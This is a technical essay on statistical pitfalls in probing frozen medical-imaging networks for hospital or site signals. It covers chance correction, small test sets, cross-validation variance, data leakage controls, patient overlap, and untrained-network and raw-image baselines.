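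Rahbar calls scores for different numbers of classes only "roughly comparable". The score depends on which hospitals are in the test as well as how many. Suppose six hospitals use three makes of scanner, two hospitals for each make, and a probe recognises the make perfectly but has no other information. It will be right half the time, so d = 0.4. The same probe would score 1 on two hospitals with different makes and 0 on two with the same make.

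If the floor at zero is applied to each random split before averaging, it biases the average slightly upward, because scores below chance become 0 and no longer cancel out the ones above. Rahbar tested on 30 percent of 546 people, or about 164. With a test set that size, d would average about 0.03 for a balanced two-class target with no signal.

| Score | Value with no information | Where comparison is fair |
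|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unbalanced data | Up to the share of the largest class | Tasks with the same class shares |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/K | Tasks with the same number of classes |
| AUC | 0.5 | Two-class tasks with any class shares |
| Chance-corrected score d | 0 | Roughly, tasks with any number of classes |
| R², for a number such as age | 0 or below | Other R² scores for similar targets |

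AUC and accuracy are not comparable, even though both are 0.5 at chance in a balanced two-class task. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of 82 percent. R² is the share of the variation in a numeric target that the probe explains, and Rahbar reports it for age separately from the other scores.

Compton and colleagues' two-hospital probes and disease probes both had two balanced classes, so their accuracies can be compared directly. The hospital probes' accuracy of 99 percent converts to a d of 0.98, and the disease probes' accuracy of 70 to 80 percent converts to a d of 0.4 to 0.6.

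### Filtering and balancing together leave few images

The table shows the effect of filtering and then subsampling 10,000 test images each from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, using the disease rates that Compton and colleagues report.

| Images kept | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 419 | 31 | 62 |
| Edema present | 1,183 | 123 | 246 |
| Pneumonia present | 682 | 484 | 968 |
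| Effusion present | 2,318 | 599 | 1,198 |
| Pneumothorax absent | 9,581 | 9,969 | 19,162 |

For images with a pneumothorax, the balanced set has about 62 of the original 20,000 images. The disease probe for pneumothorax within PadChest also uses 62 images, 31 positive and 31 negative. These have to be divided between fitting and testing. If a fifth are for testing, the score depends on about 12 images, leaving about 50 to fit a boundary in 1,024 dimensions.

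A perfect score on 12 images is good evidence that the probe beats chance, since guessing would get one about once in 4,096 attempts. It is weaker evidence that the probe's accuracy is near perfect, because a probe with a true accuracy of 78 percent would get all 12 right about 5 percent of the time.

Compton and colleagues left out balanced sets below a minimum size, but the published paper gives that size only as "N < ....", with the number missing. Readers therefore can't tell whether the results include the pneumothorax probes on PadChest, or how small the smallest remaining test was. This matters little for the main finding, because images without a given disease are plentiful and also gave near-perfect scores for identifying the hospital. It matters more for the disease probes, which always need images with the disease.

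### How far luck can move a score from chance

A probe with no information won't score exactly 50 percent on a finite test set. The number of correct answers among n independent images follows a binomial distribution, and about 95 percent of scores fall within

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of the chance level p. With two balanced classes, this is about ±22 percentage points for 20 test images, ±12 for 62, ±7 for 200 and ±3 for 1,000. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide to psychiatric imaging, cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached as much as 70 percent on small datasets with uninformative two-class labels.

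To decide whether a score beats chance, a researcher can calculate the lowest score that guessing would reach no more than 5 percent of the time. With 20 images and two classes, that is 15 correct, or 75 percent. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a study of brain recordings, gives a threshold of 56 percent for 200 trials. More classes lower the threshold along with the chance level. *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding*, a study of responses to speech, gives a threshold of 115 correct answers out of 300, or 38.3 percent, for three balanced classes.

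When there are many probes, some will pass such a threshold by luck. Compton and colleagues' design allows up to 18 probes for each of 90 networks, or 1,620 in all. If none of the embeddings contained any information, about 80 probes could pass at the 5 percent level.

Keeping the surplus images from the larger class only partly reduces this uncertainty. If all 419 MIMIC-CXR images and all 31 PadChest images with a pneumothorax were available for testing, the 95 percent range for balanced accuracy would be about ±9 points around chance, compared with ±12 for the balanced set of 62. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 31 PadChest images, which both test sets include.

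The binomial formula also assumes that the images are independent. CheXpert has more than three images per patient on average, and a probe that is wrong about one image of a patient is likely to be wrong about the others, so the true spread is wider than the formula gives. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole patients instead of images, or by testing on one image per patient.

### Repeated splits and their spread

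On a small dataset, the score also depends on which images are in the test set, so researchers often repeat the random split many times, refit the probe each time and average the scores. Rahbar used 50 splits and reported the range of the middle 90 percent of results. A single split could move a site score by 0.03 to 0.05. For diagnosis, pretraining appeared to help on one split, but the benefit almost disappeared in the average.

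That range comes from 50 splits of the same 546 people. A confidence interval should reflect how much the score would change with a new sample of people, so the range should not be read as one. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) separates the variance due to the sample of people from the variance due to the random splits. More splits can reduce only the variance due to the splits.

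Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the formula for the variance of an average over R random splits, which comes from earlier work by Nadeau and Bengio:

variance = σ²/R + τ(R − 1)/R

Here σ² is the variance of the score from a single split, and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same data. As R grows, the first part shrinks towards zero and the second approaches τ. Nadeau and Bengio suggest that τ is roughly σ² times the share of the data used for testing, which would be 0.3σ² for Rahbar's splits. The variance of the scores between splits would then be about 0.7σ². Treating the 50 splits as independent would give a standard error of 0.12σ for their average, but the true value is about 0.56σ, nearly five times larger. Adding more splits would shrink the calculated error towards zero, even with no new patients.

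Nadeau and Bengio's correction to the t-test can reverse a conclusion. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example comparing two algorithms over 50 splits, with nine times as much data for training as for testing. The average difference is 0.025, and its standard deviation across splits is 0.040. An ordinary t-test gives p = 0.000055. The correction multiplies the standard deviation by √(1/50 + 1/9) instead of √(1/50), which raises the p-value to 0.091. The correction is approximate, and Eve and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator in a broad class is unbiased for this variance in general.

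The range of the middle 90 percent describes single splits, so unlike the standard error, it does not narrow as the number of splits grows. Under the same approximation, it would be too wide to serve as a 90 percent confidence interval for the average. It fairly describes how much one split can mislead, but the number of distinct people tested is a better guide to uncertainty about new patients. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, estimates error bars of about ±10 percentage points for 100 samples in brain imaging, which matches the binomial formula, and warns that the standard error across folds strongly underestimates them.

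Repeating the split is still worthwhile. In experiments by Eve and colleagues on real data, including tissue slides, averaging 20 splits reduced test noise as much as a test set about 11 times larger would have. K-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into K parts and tests on each in turn, is usually better than random splits because it tests every image equally often. O'Connell and Speiser show that this removes most of the variance due to splitting.

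The AUC calls for caution under K-fold cross-validation, which usually calculates it within each part of the data. With 31 positive and 31 negative images split into ten parts, each part has about three of each, so the AUC uses only about a tenth of the 961 possible positive-negative pairs. A variant called paired K-fold uses all of them.

### When unequal sets reverse a conclusion

Unequal classes can also distort measures that involve no trained classifier. In *CANDOR*, Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) tested whether frozen networks place images of the same disease near each other. For each image with a given finding, they used embeddings to find the five most similar images with the finding and the five most similar without it, all from the same hospital and view. They called the image discordant if it was more similar, on average, to the five without the finding. The discordance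 rate is the share of images with the finding that are discordant, so a lower rate is better.

In their main analysis, they searched among equal numbers of images with and without the finding, up to 4,000 of each, which puts chance at 0.5. They tested 11 networks on 12 chest findings in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and each network's average discordance rate was between 0.277 and 0.463, better than chance. To test whether the equal numbers mattered, they repeated the search among all the available images, and the rates rose to between 0.732 and 0.927. If 0.5 were still used as the chance level, every network would appear to do worse than chance.

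The reversal occurs because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by luck. The effect is easy to calculate with one neighbour instead of five. If the embeddings contain no information about the finding, every candidate is equally likely to be the nearest. Pneumothorax appears in 4.2 percent of MIMIC-CXR images, so the nearest neighbour would lack it about 96 percent of the time. A classifier gets the same advantage by always predicting the larger class.

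When the two sets are equal in size and the embeddings carry no information, swapping the sets' labels changes nothing, so either set is equally likely to be closer and chance is 0.5. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the labels, which gave a median discordance rate of 0.498 with equal sets and 0.996 with unequal ones. With the real labels and unequal sets, the median was 0.929. This is much worse than 0.5 but better than the 0.996 from shuffled labels, so the networks' disease information was detectable even with unequal sets.

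The imbalance affected the ranking of the networks much less. The rankings with equal and unequal sets had a correlation of 0.891, so the imbalance would have misled a researcher choosing the best network less than one asking whether any network could recognise disease. Comparisons between findings were less reliable with unequal sets. The discordance rate rose steeply as a finding became rarer (a correlation of −0.883 with the number of positive images), but with equal sets this relationship almost vanished (−0.084).

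## The single-hospital control and the leaks it can and cannot catch

When the classes are balanced, guessing earns a known score. A probe can beat that score even if the embedding contains no hospital information, because information about the test images or their labels can leak into its training. The same image may be in both the training and test sets, or the researcher may have chosen which features to keep using all the labels, including those of the test images. These errors are especially risky with a probe that has 1,024 inputs, because it has enough weights to memorise hundreds of images.

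### How many images a linear probe can memorise

The earlier limit of 1,025 points for a probe on 1,024 numbers is one case of a theorem in Cover (1965), which also applies to larger sets of points. Orhan (2014) gives a short derivation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

With two classes, there are 2ᵖ ways to label p points. Let C(p, N) be the number of these labellings that a boundary with N adjustable weights can reproduce without error. Now add one more point. If a boundary that fits the existing labels can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If no such boundary can pass through it, the old labelling gives rise to only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so C(p, N − 1) of the old labellings count twice. This gives

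C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and applying the rule repeatedly, starting from a single point, gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

For example, four points in a plane, with no three in a line, can be given two labels in 16 ways. A straight line has two weights and an offset, so N = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings that a line can separate. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail are those in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

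For a probe on 1,024 numbers, the offset b counts as one more weight, so N = 1,025. The share of labellings that the probe can fit perfectly then falls steeply around 2,050 points:

| Training images | Share of labellings a probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,025 | 100% |
| 1,900 | 99.97% |
| 2,000 | 87% |
| 2,050 | 50% |
| 2,100 | 14% |
| 2,200 | 0.07% |

Many hospital probes fall in the top row. Even the balanced set of 1,198 effusion images from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest leaves only 958 for training if a fifth are held out for testing. A probe could fit those 958 perfectly even if their hospital labels were random, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence of a hospital signal.

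The theorem assumes the points are in general position, meaning they have no special alignment, such as three on one line in the plane. Two copies of the same image with different labels would break this condition. A support vector machine may also leave some training errors to keep its weights small. The counts therefore describe what a probe can fit, and a particular probe may fit less.

Cover also asked when the training points determine the class of a new one. He called the answer ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data put the new point in one class and others put it in the other. He found that ambiguity is likely unless the number of training points exceeds the capacity of the boundaries, which is two points per weight, or 2,050 here. For randomly labelled points that a boundary can still separate, the probability of ambiguity falls to about 11 percent at 10,250 points.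 Probes often do well on unseen images with much less training data than this, because the hospital labels are not random and the fitting method tends to produce some boundaries rather than others. But the training score can't show whether a probe will do well on unseen images. That has to be tested on the unseen images themselves, so a leak between the training and test images is serious.

### Predicting the hospital when there is only one

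Compton and colleagues ran hospital prediction on CheXpert images alone and got a validation accuracy of about 50 percent. They present this as a sanity check that their near-perfect hospital scores were not due to data leakage, faulty evaluation or the large number of dimensions.

Compton and colleagues do not explain how they labelled the images for this check. All CheXpert images come from the same hospital, so a probe trained on the true labels could be right every time by always predicting "CheXpert". The score of 50 percent suggests that they instead split the images arbitrarily into two equal groups and treated the groups as two hospitals. The guide to their released code covers how to train and balance the disease networks, but not the probe or this check, so it is unclear whether they assigned the arbitrary labels to images or to patients. The control can detect patient overlap only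 if they assigned them to patients.

If both groups are random samples from one hospital, their images differ only by chance. A probe that scores well above 50 percent on the test images must therefore be doing so because of an error in the procedure. If such an error had produced the 99 percent score between hospitals, the control should have scored high too.

This reasoning works only if the control has about as many training images as the real probe, because memorisation depends on that number. Suppose the researcher mistakenly scores the probe on its own training images. The balanced pneumonia set for MIMIC-CXR and PadChest provides about 774 training images, and the probe can get all of them right even with random labels, which makes the error obvious. The set without pneumothorax provides 15,330, and a least-squares probe would get only about 61 percent of those right if the embeddings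 behaved like random vectors. That is still detectably above chance on thousands of images, but with a control of this size the researcher could easily miss a partial overlap between training and test images that would matter a great deal with 774.

The same figures limit how much of a real score memorisation could explain. If a probe would reach only 61 percent by memorising the test images themselves, memorisation can't account for a hospital score of 99 percent on a set of that size.

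Compton and colleagues report a single rounded figure and do not state the network, the disease label or the number of images. On 200 independent test images, a control could score anywhere between about 43 and 57 percent by chance. Repeating the control with a hundred different arbitrary divisions takes little compute, since the embeddings stay the same and only the probe needs refitting. The average would then reveal a small leak that would not be visible in one run.

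### Pseudo-datasets of everyday photographs

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, ran a closely related control and described the labels precisely. Their main experiment trained networks to tell which of three large collections of internet images a picture came from. With a million training images from each collection, the network correctly classified 84.7 percent of unseen images, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. To test what would happen if the collections did not differ, they drew three "pseudo-datasets" from one of them, a collection of Flickr photographs, sampling without replacement so that no photograph could appear in two sets.

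With 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images per set, the network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images but only about 33 percent on unseen images. A linear probe fitted to random labels shows the same pattern, but a network with millions of weights can memorise far more. At 100,000 images per set, training failed to converge. Random changes to the training images, such as cropping, make memorisation harder, and with them training failed to converge at 10,000 images per set.

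The real collections showed the opposite pattern. Without random changes, accuracy on unseen images rose from 43.2 percent with 10,000 images per collection to 71.9 percent with 100,000 and 76.8 percent with a million. Adding the random changes raised accuracy further. More data helped because the network was learning differences that recur in new images.

Researchers can also use this contrast with hospital probes by plotting the test score against the number of training images. The score should rise or stay level if it reflects a genuine hospital signal. If it depends on memorised images or patients, it should fall towards chance once the training set is much larger than the number of weights.

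Liu and He also fitted linear probes to frozen networks. Using a network trained on a standard set of labelled photographs, but without the labels, a probe identified which of the three collections an image came from with 76.2 percent accuracy. They ran the pseudo-dataset check only on networks trained end to end, so it cannot detect errors that might arise only in the probing step, such as a mistake in saving the embeddings. To catch such errors, a control should go through the same steps as the score it is meant to support.

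### Shuffling the hospital labels

A permutation test keeps the images from both hospitals and shuffles their labels. The researcher first records the real probe's test score, then shuffles the labels, refits the probe and scores it again. After B shuffles, let b be the number that scored at least as high as the real labels. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. It also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. If none of 99 shuffles matches the real score, p = 0.01, and if none of 999 does, p = 0.001. If 40 of 999 do, p = 41/1,000, or 0.041.

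Shuffling produces a distribution of scores, which shows the chance level and the spread for the exact data and procedure in use. This helps when neither is easy to calculate, as with the discordance rate of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, for which shuffling gave a chance level of 0.996 with unequal sets. Shuffling also accounts for a small test set, because every shuffle uses the same one.

A low p-value, however, shows only that the probe scores better than it would if the labels had nothing to do with the images. A probe will almost certainly do so for hospitals whose images differ as much as those of MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. With 4,000 test images, a hospital probe that is right 55 percent of the time could easily reach p = 0.001, as could one that is right 99 percent of the time. The shuffled scores are often more useful than the p-value. If they average 50 percent, the procedure has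 passed roughly the same test as the single-hospital control, but an average of 60 percent means something is wrong, even if the real score is much higher.

Each shuffled group in the permutation test contains images from both hospitals, while the arbitrary groups in the single-hospital control all come from one. The groups don't differ systematically in either test, so both should score at chance. The permutation test has the advantage of using exactly the images behind the real score. The single-hospital control is easier to explain, and it can use all the images from a large hospital when the other has few.

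### Control tasks and selectivity

Research on language models uses a control that looks similar but measures something else. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence, such as noun or verb, from the internal activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

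They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 percent and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was 0.1 points better on the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. Still, the linear probe's 71.2 percent on the random tags shows that it can also memorise a great deal. Limiting its weights to ten independent combinations lowered its control score to 64.0 percent and reduced its real score by only 0.2 points.

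A probe can score far above chance on the random tags in test sentences because the same words occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang point out that the highest possible score is the share of test words that also appear in training, plus chance accuracy on the others. If the single-hospital control is set up properly, its labels don't carry over from training images to test images, so even a perfect memoriser should score 50 percent. Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorise, whereas the single-hospital control tests whether memorising helps on the test set.

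Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of individual words and that it is less clear how to apply them more broadly. In medical imaging, patients are a close equivalent to words, because a patient can have several images just as a word can occur several times. A researcher could give each patient a random label and put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. The probe's test score would then show how well it can recognise patients from the embedding.

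That score would depend on the network as well as the probe, an objection Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raise against selectivity in *Probing via Prompting*. They argue that if only the probe does the memorising, its control score should be the same whatever numbers it receives. They tested this by assigning each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and fitting probes to GPT-2, a language model, and to a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Logistic regression scored 48.75 percent on the trained model and 35.76 percent on the random one, while a small neural network scored 69.58 and 45.71 percent. Both probes scored higher on the trained model, evidently because it made the words easier to tell apart.

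The objection is right about selectivity as a measure of the probe alone. In medical imaging, a network that represents each patient's anatomy in detail would give a high patient-memorisation score, and subtracting that score from the hospital score would penalise the network for something unrelated to hospitals. We can therefore infer little about one network from another's memorisation score. Hewitt and Liang found a similar effect between two layers of ELMo. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0 points). Comparing hospital scores between layers would raise the same problem if patients appeared in both the training and test sets. The objection does not weaken the single-hospital control with separate patients, because its expected score is 50 percent for any embedding.

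### Errors that a full rerun exposes

The simplest leak is a test image that is also in the training set. If the probe can memorise its training images and a share f of the test images are copies of them, the control's accuracy will be f + (1 − f)/2, which is 60 percent for a 20 percent overlap and 100 percent for a complete overlap. Copies can arise when a researcher enlarges a small class by repeating its images before splitting the data into training and test sets. A control with equal groups doesn't need this step, so it would miss the error unless the researcher made one arbitrary group as small as the rarer class and repeated its images in the same way.

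Using the test labels to choose features can inflate accuracy more. Suppose a researcher has 100 images and, to keep the probe small, picks the 20 of 1,024 features that correlate best with the hospital across all 100. Even if every feature is independent noise, the best 20 will have correlations averaging about 0.27 in absolute value. A classifier that adds them up, each with the sign of its correlation, would classify roughly 88 percent of the images correctly. Splitting the data afterwards does not help, because the features were chosen for correlations that are present in both the training and test images. Choosing the features from the training images alone would return accuracy to 50 percent.

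The control exposes this error only if the researcher repeats the feature selection with the arbitrary labels. The 20 features already chosen fit the real hospital labels but not the arbitrary ones, so reusing them would give a control score of 50 percent and make a faulty analysis look sound. The same applies to any earlier step that uses labels, including the choice of which layer or network to report.

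Tuning on the test set is a milder leak. Suppose a researcher tries ten probe settings on the same 200 test images and reports the best score. If the probe were only guessing and the ten scores were independent, that best score would average about 55 percent. Real settings give similar scores, so the gain would be smaller. A single control run could not distinguish this gain from luck, but the average of a hundred runs could.

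The control also catches scoring mistakes, such as calculating accuracy on the training set or leaving the label among the input features, again provided that the arbitrary labels pass through the same code as the real ones. It will miss a column with the hospital's name that has slipped into the features, because that column is constant within CheXpert. Shuffling the labels would not expose it either, because the column would still hold the true names. A researcher has to look for such a column directly.

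If the real classes are unequal in size, the control's two groups should have the same proportions. A control score far above 50 percent would then show that accuracy is the wrong measure. A control with two equal groups would score 50 percent even if the probe on the real data were only predicting the larger hospital.

### Differences that a single hospital cannot show

Other problems come from real differences between the two sets of images, and arbitrarily splitting one hospital's images removes those differences. File processing is the clearest example. Dack and Dai converted the NIH and PadChest images from PNG to JPG to match the other two collections. Without this step, a probe might separate NIH from CheXpert by traces of the file format. The control would score 50 percent with or without the conversion, because both halves of CheXpert have the same format.

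A researcher can introduce such a difference without noticing, for instance by loading each hospital's images with a separate script and resizing them with two different methods. To test for this, the researcher can run a random half of one hospital's images through the other hospital's script. If a probe can then tell the halves apart, the scripts alone produce a detectable difference.

The control also cannot detect differences between the patients at different hospitals. Two random halves of CheXpert have nearly the same mix of ages, diagnoses and severity of illness, even if CheXpert's patients differ greatly from PadChest's. The fixed attribute, matching and regression address those differences, and a control score of 50 percent does not justify omitting these methods.

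The control can also miss the bias that Snoek and colleagues found when they regressed out a variable on the whole dataset at once. That bias grows with the correlation between the variable and the predicted one. Arbitrary groups barely differ in age, so after regressing out age, the control would score close to 50 percent even if the same correction badly distorted the comparison between two hospitals with patients of different ages. To expose that error, the arbitrary groups would have to differ in age as much as the hospitals do.

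### Two images of one patient

Whether the control detects patient overlap depends on how the researcher assigns the labels. Suppose each patient has one image in the training set and one in the test set, and the embeddings reflect the patient's anatomy but contain no hospital information. The probe then gives the test image the label it learned from the same patient's training image.

| Who receives the label | The patient's two labels | Accuracy on the test images |
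|---|---|---|
| Each image, at random | Agree half the time | 50% |
| Each patient, at random | Always agree | 100% |
| Each patient, by true hospital | Always agree | 100% |

In the real task, both images of a patient come from the same hospital, so a probe can get the right answer by recognising the patient. If the control gives each image its own arbitrary label, recognising the patient no longer helps, and the control scores 50 percent even though patient overlap has inflated the real score to 100 percent. Giving each patient one arbitrary label means both images share it, so the control detects the overlap.

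The same mistake can make a permutation test misleading. The probe in this example would score 100 percent on the real labels even without any hospital signal. Shuffling labels between images would give scores that are all near 50 percent, so 999 shuffles would give p = 0.001. Shuffling labels between patients would give scores of 100 percent, the same as the real labels, so p would be 1.

A random split by image almost inevitably puts some patients in both the training and test sets. If 80 percent of the images are used for training and a patient with two images has one in the test set, there is an 80 percent chance that the other is in the training set. For a test image from a patient with three images, slightly fewer than the CheXpert average, the chance that at least one of the patient's other images is in the training set is 96 percent. With four images, it is 99 percent.

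Real probes recognise only some of the patients they were trained on, and the share depends on the size of the training set. Suppose there are 400 training images, each of a different patient, and every test image is a second image of one of those patients. If a patient's two embeddings have a correlation of 0.8 and otherwise behave like random vectors, a probe that fits its training labels with the smallest possible weights would predict the patient's training label about 95 percent of the time. With 15,330 patients, a least-squares probe would predict it only about 58 percent of the time, because 1,025 weights are too few to fit that many separate labels. Real embeddings are more regular than random vectors, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that patient overlap is mainly a danger for small training sets.

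### Splitting by patient, slide or site

To keep the same patient from appearing in both training and testing, researchers can assign each patient, with all of their images, to one or the other. Dack and Dai did this when they trained networks to tell the four chest X-ray collections apart. They used the split supplied with the NIH images and divided the patients in the other three collections at random, with 80 percent for training. They suggest that patient overlap between training and testing may explain why many networks for detecting COVID-19 had reported accuracies over 99 percent but proved unusable in clinics, though they did not measure the effect.

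A brain MRI scan is a three-dimensional volume, and many researchers cut it into two-dimensional slices to get more training images. Neighbouring slices of one brain look almost identical. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) compared splitting the data by slice with splitting it by person for networks that detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. They report that splitting by slice raised test accuracy by 29 and 30 percent on two Alzheimer's collections, and by 48 and 55 percent on two Parkinson's collections.

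They also ran what amounts to a single-hospital control. On a set of brain scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the networks scored about 96 percent when the data were split by slice and about 50 percent when they were split by person. Because the diagnoses were random, no real disease signal could have contributed to the 96 percent. These were whole networks, which can memorise more than a linear probe, but the experiment shows that patient overlap alone can produce a nearly perfect score. It also suggests running the control twice, once with patients kept apart, where the score should be 50 percent, and once with images split at random, where any excess over 50 percent measures how much the overlap helps.

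In pathology, the equivalent of a slice is a tile. A scanned slide of tissue is too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut it into small squares, often thousands per slide. Tiles from one slide share the same staining and tissue. Splitting the data by slide only partly solves this, because a patient may have several slides, so splitting by patient is again safer.

Testing on patients the network has never seen is not always enough. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of data from many hospitals. Networks could identify which hospital had contributed a slide, and features such as survival, mutations and tumour stage varied between hospitals. A network could therefore predict those features partly by recognising the hospital.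 When the same hospitals supply both training and test patients, this makes the accuracy look better than it would be at other hospitals. The paper proposes keeping all the patients from a hospital in the same part of the data, and uses an optimisation method to choose parts with similar shares of each outcome.

For disease probes trained on pooled hospitals, splitting the data by site removes the hospital shortcut, which splitting by patient would leave intact. A drop in accuracy after splitting by site could come from losing this shortcut, but it could also come from testing on images from an unfamiliar scanner or group of patients, which could lower accuracy even for a probe that relied only on disease.

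We can't test a hospital probe by splitting the data by site, because the probe can only predict hospitals that were in its training data. We can split the data by smaller units within each hospital instead. If a hospital has two scanners, for example, we can fit the probe on images from the first and test it on images from the second. A high score would show that the signal isn't peculiar to one machine.

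Compton and colleagues split the data for their disease networks by patient and took the probes' embeddings from the test patients, so the networks had not trained on anyone whose images the probes used. They then split those embeddings into one set to fit the probes and another to score them, but they do not say whether they kept each patient's images in the same set. If some patients had images in both sets, and if the control's arbitrary labels were assigned to images instead of patients, the control's 50 percent score would not have revealed the overlap.

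Overlap is still unlikely to explain their main result. The hospital scores were near perfect for images without a given disease as well as for images with it, and the sets without it are often large enough that a linear probe could gain only a little from recognising patients. Overlap could affect the disease probes more, because their balanced sets are often small and two images of one patient will often have the same disease label. Any overlap would have raised the disease probes' scores of 70 to 80 percent, making the true gap between hospital and disease scores wider than the one Compton and colleagues report.

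## Untrained networks and raw images: where the hospital signal comes from

A hospital score can be free of leakage and still have nothing to do with the network's training. Rahbar gives three possible reasons a probe can predict an attribute from a frozen network. Training may have taught the network to represent the attribute. The architecture may preserve it even when the weights are random. Or the attribute may be clear enough in the raw image that the probe doesn't need a network.

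Two controls help tell these apart. The untrained-network control runs the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. The raw-image control runs it on the pixels with no network, usually after shrinking the image so the probe has fewer weights to fit. Neither needs new data, and together they took Rahbar a few hours of computing. Papers on medical networks still often omit them. For example, the papers introducing BrainLM and Brain-JEPA, two widely used networks for brain activity scans, include no test of an untrained copy and do not report how well a probe could identify the scanning site.

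### Site scores with and without training

Rahbar applied both controls to brain MRI scans from ABIDE, a public collection that many research centres assembled to study autism. The first part, ABIDE-I, supplied scans of 546 people from six sites. The second part, ABIDE-II, has scans of 989 people from 15 sites, and the main comparison used six of those sites. None of them overlap with the ABIDE-I sites, so they test whether the result holds at new sites.

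Rahbar preprocessed the scans only lightly, putting each in a standard orientation, resampling it to voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 1.7 mm wide, scaling its brightness from 0 to 1, and cropping or padding it to a cube of 96 voxels a side. Rahbar left the skull in the image and did not align the brains with one another.

Three networks processed these scans, all with the same architecture, SwinUNETR. One came pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and another came pretrained on CT scans. The third had random weights. The architecture has five stages, which produce 48, 96, 192, 384 and 768 maps. Averaging each map over the whole volume gives an embedding at each of five depths. These are the site scores for ABIDE-I, averaged over 50 splits and corrected for chance, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

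| Network | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain MRI | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pretrained on CT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Untrained | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

At the deepest layer, the pretrained networks scored 0.948 and 0.926, and the untrained one scored 0.956. The difference between 0.948 and 0.956 is about one person in a test set of 164. On ABIDE-II, the pretrained networks scored 0.87 and 0.79 at the deepest layer, and the untrained one scored 0.88. Age, sex and diagnosis were much harder to predict than site at every depth.

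Rahbar also compared the networks on 200 matched splits of ABIDE-I. The untrained network scored higher by 0.007 and 0.018 on average, and tests for equivalence within 0.05 gave p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰. All the splits draw on the same people, so the small average differences are more informative than the p-values.

A vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, and a three-dimensional ResNet gave similar results with random weights. Rahbar built each architecture with three sets of random weights and tested them on images from 331 people. In the deepest layer, the site scores averaged 0.973 for SwinUNETR, 0.916 for the transformer and 0.987 for the ResNet.

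### How random weights can preserve a scanner's mark

It may seem odd that a network with random weights is useful for anything. A single random filter shows how it can be. At each position in the scan, the filter multiplies the nearby brightness values by fixed random weights and adds up the results. Suppose its weights sum to zero, so that it gives zero wherever the image is uniform. Many networks then replace negative outputs with zero and, at the end, average over all positions. If the filter's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, that average is

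s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4s

If one scanner's images have twice as much grain as another's, s doubles, and so does the average. This one number in the embedding can separate the two scanners, although nobody trained the filter to detect grain. Real networks include normalisation steps that complicate the arithmetic. But they also have hundreds of filters, each measuring a different mixture of brightness and texture, and a linear probe can combine them.

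This mechanism is more sensitive to differences that affect the whole image, as scanner differences often do. A sign of disease only a few millimetres across barely changes an average over the whole volume. Training can produce filters that respond strongly to such a sign, but random filters would do so only by chance.

### Twelve voxels a side

For the raw-image control, Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 by 12 by 12 voxels and fitted the probe directly to those 1,728 values. It scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex, and explained 7 percent of the variation in age.

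Each of these voxels covers a cube nearly 14 mm wide, so the folds of the brain disappear and only the broad pattern of brightness and the size and position of the head remain. A probe can evidently detect the site from these coarse features. The score comes from a single split of 331 people, which is too little to tell whether the raw image is slightly better or worse than the networks, but it does show that a probe can do about as well without a network.

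Some of this coarse signal may come from how the scan frames the head. Padding adds empty voxels wherever a scan covers less than the full 163 mm of the cube, so scans from sites that cover a smaller area could have wider empty borders. Sites may also differ in how much of the neck they include. Running the control again after removing the skull and aligning the heads would show how much of the signal depends on framing. A framing effect would not change the comparison between networks, because all three received the same scans.

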